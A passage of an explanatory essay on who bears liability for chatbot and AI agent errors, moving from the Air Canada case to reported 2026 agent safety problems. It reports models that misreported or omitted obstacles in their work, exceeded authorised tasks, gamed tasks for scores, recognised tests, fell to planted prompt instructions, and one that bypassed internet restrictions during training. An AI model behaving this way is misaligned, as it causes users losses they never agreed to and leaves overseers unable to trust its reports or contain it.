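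According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

### Whether "unavoidable" is an excuse

Even if every model makes some mistakes, as a provider might argue, the operator decides what the model is allowed to answer. Air Canada could have had its software print the bereavement policy word for word, like the shop assistant that can only send approved statements. The operator can also prevent mistakes far more cheaply than its customers can. If 10,000 customers a month each make a £3 phone call to check an answer, they spend £30,000 on checks that one employee could have made unnecessary.

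The excuse has some force in law. Negligence depends on reasonable care, so a company that tested its chatbot, restricted what it could say about refunds and corrected mistakes quickly might escape liability for an odd error that got through. The EU directive also lets a maker avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

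That defence might work for an unexpected habit like the goblins, if one ever harmed someone, but it works badly for hallucination, which the whole industry knows about. If a company expects its chatbot to be wrong 2 percent of the time, it has a reason to plan for the customers who get those wrong answers, as shops plan for returns. Otherwise the company could use a proof that errors are inevitable as an excuse to ignore errors it could predict.

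### When the chatbot can act

Air Canada's chatbot only gave advice, so Moffatt could have checked it before he paid. If an AI agent can buy the ticket itself, the user can't check first unless the agent stops to ask. The agent also has more opportunities to go wrong. If each action has an independent 1 percent chance of a mistake, a task with 50 actions has about a 39 percent chance of at least one.

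In September 2026, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October, was not ready. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task the user had authorised without checking back. An agent that exceeds its task can cause losses the user never agreed to risk, and inaccurate reports of its actions make those losses harder to notice.

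OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, called this a trade-off. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the model had become less prone to "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult, and that the company had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The two may be connected. An agent that can't open a locked file might stop and say so, which is annoying if the user would happily have supplied the password. Or it might search the computer for the password, which gets the job done in a way the user may not have wanted.

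OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, with what Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as stronger safeguards. The new model did not solve the reporting problem. According to OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it and a smaller model released with it did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A hypothetical agent told to check 200 invoices might report that it had finished without mentioning that it couldn't open 12 of them. This comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how much the new model improved on the one that OpenAI shelved. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising tests, which makes its good results less reassuring.

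Agents differ even more than the news assistants did. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports how often the security company Gray Swan found models gaming a task for a better score instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios, while Claude Fable 5.2 had 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 had 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8 percent. With so few scenarios, small differences may not mean much, but a gap between 1 and 60 percent is hard to dismiss. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is compatible with OpenAI's own finding, since an agent can do a task honestly and still omit difficulties from its report.

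Users can't rely much on a brand name either. Gray Swan also tested whether instructions planted in a prompt could change a model's behaviour. Only 2.3 percent of these attacks worked on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had done worst at gaming tasks. On Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3 percent of the attacks worked.

Users can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, even though they can't make it honest. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes prompts that tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check in before doing anything irreversible or destructive. For example, suppose each action has a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong, and a confirmation takes £1 worth of the user's attention and catches 90 percent of mistakes. Confirming an action that costs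 £2 to undo prevents less than a penny in losses on average, while confirming an irreversible one that could cost £500 prevents £2.25. Confirming every step would therefore waste money, and a user who has to approve 40 steps in a row may stop reading them.

A prompt like this is only an instruction, and tests of GPT-6.1 Astra showed that a model may go beyond its instructions. Withholding access is safer if the software enforcing the restriction works. On 20 September, during training, another OpenAI model that was supposed to be offline bypassed its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. An agent can do a lot in that time, so detecting a mistake quickly is not enough if nobody can stop or reverse it.

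An ordinary user can prepare for an agent's unpredictable behavior by giving it a copy of a folder to work on and keeping the original where the agent can't reach it. If the agent deletes everything, the user loses only the work done on the copy.
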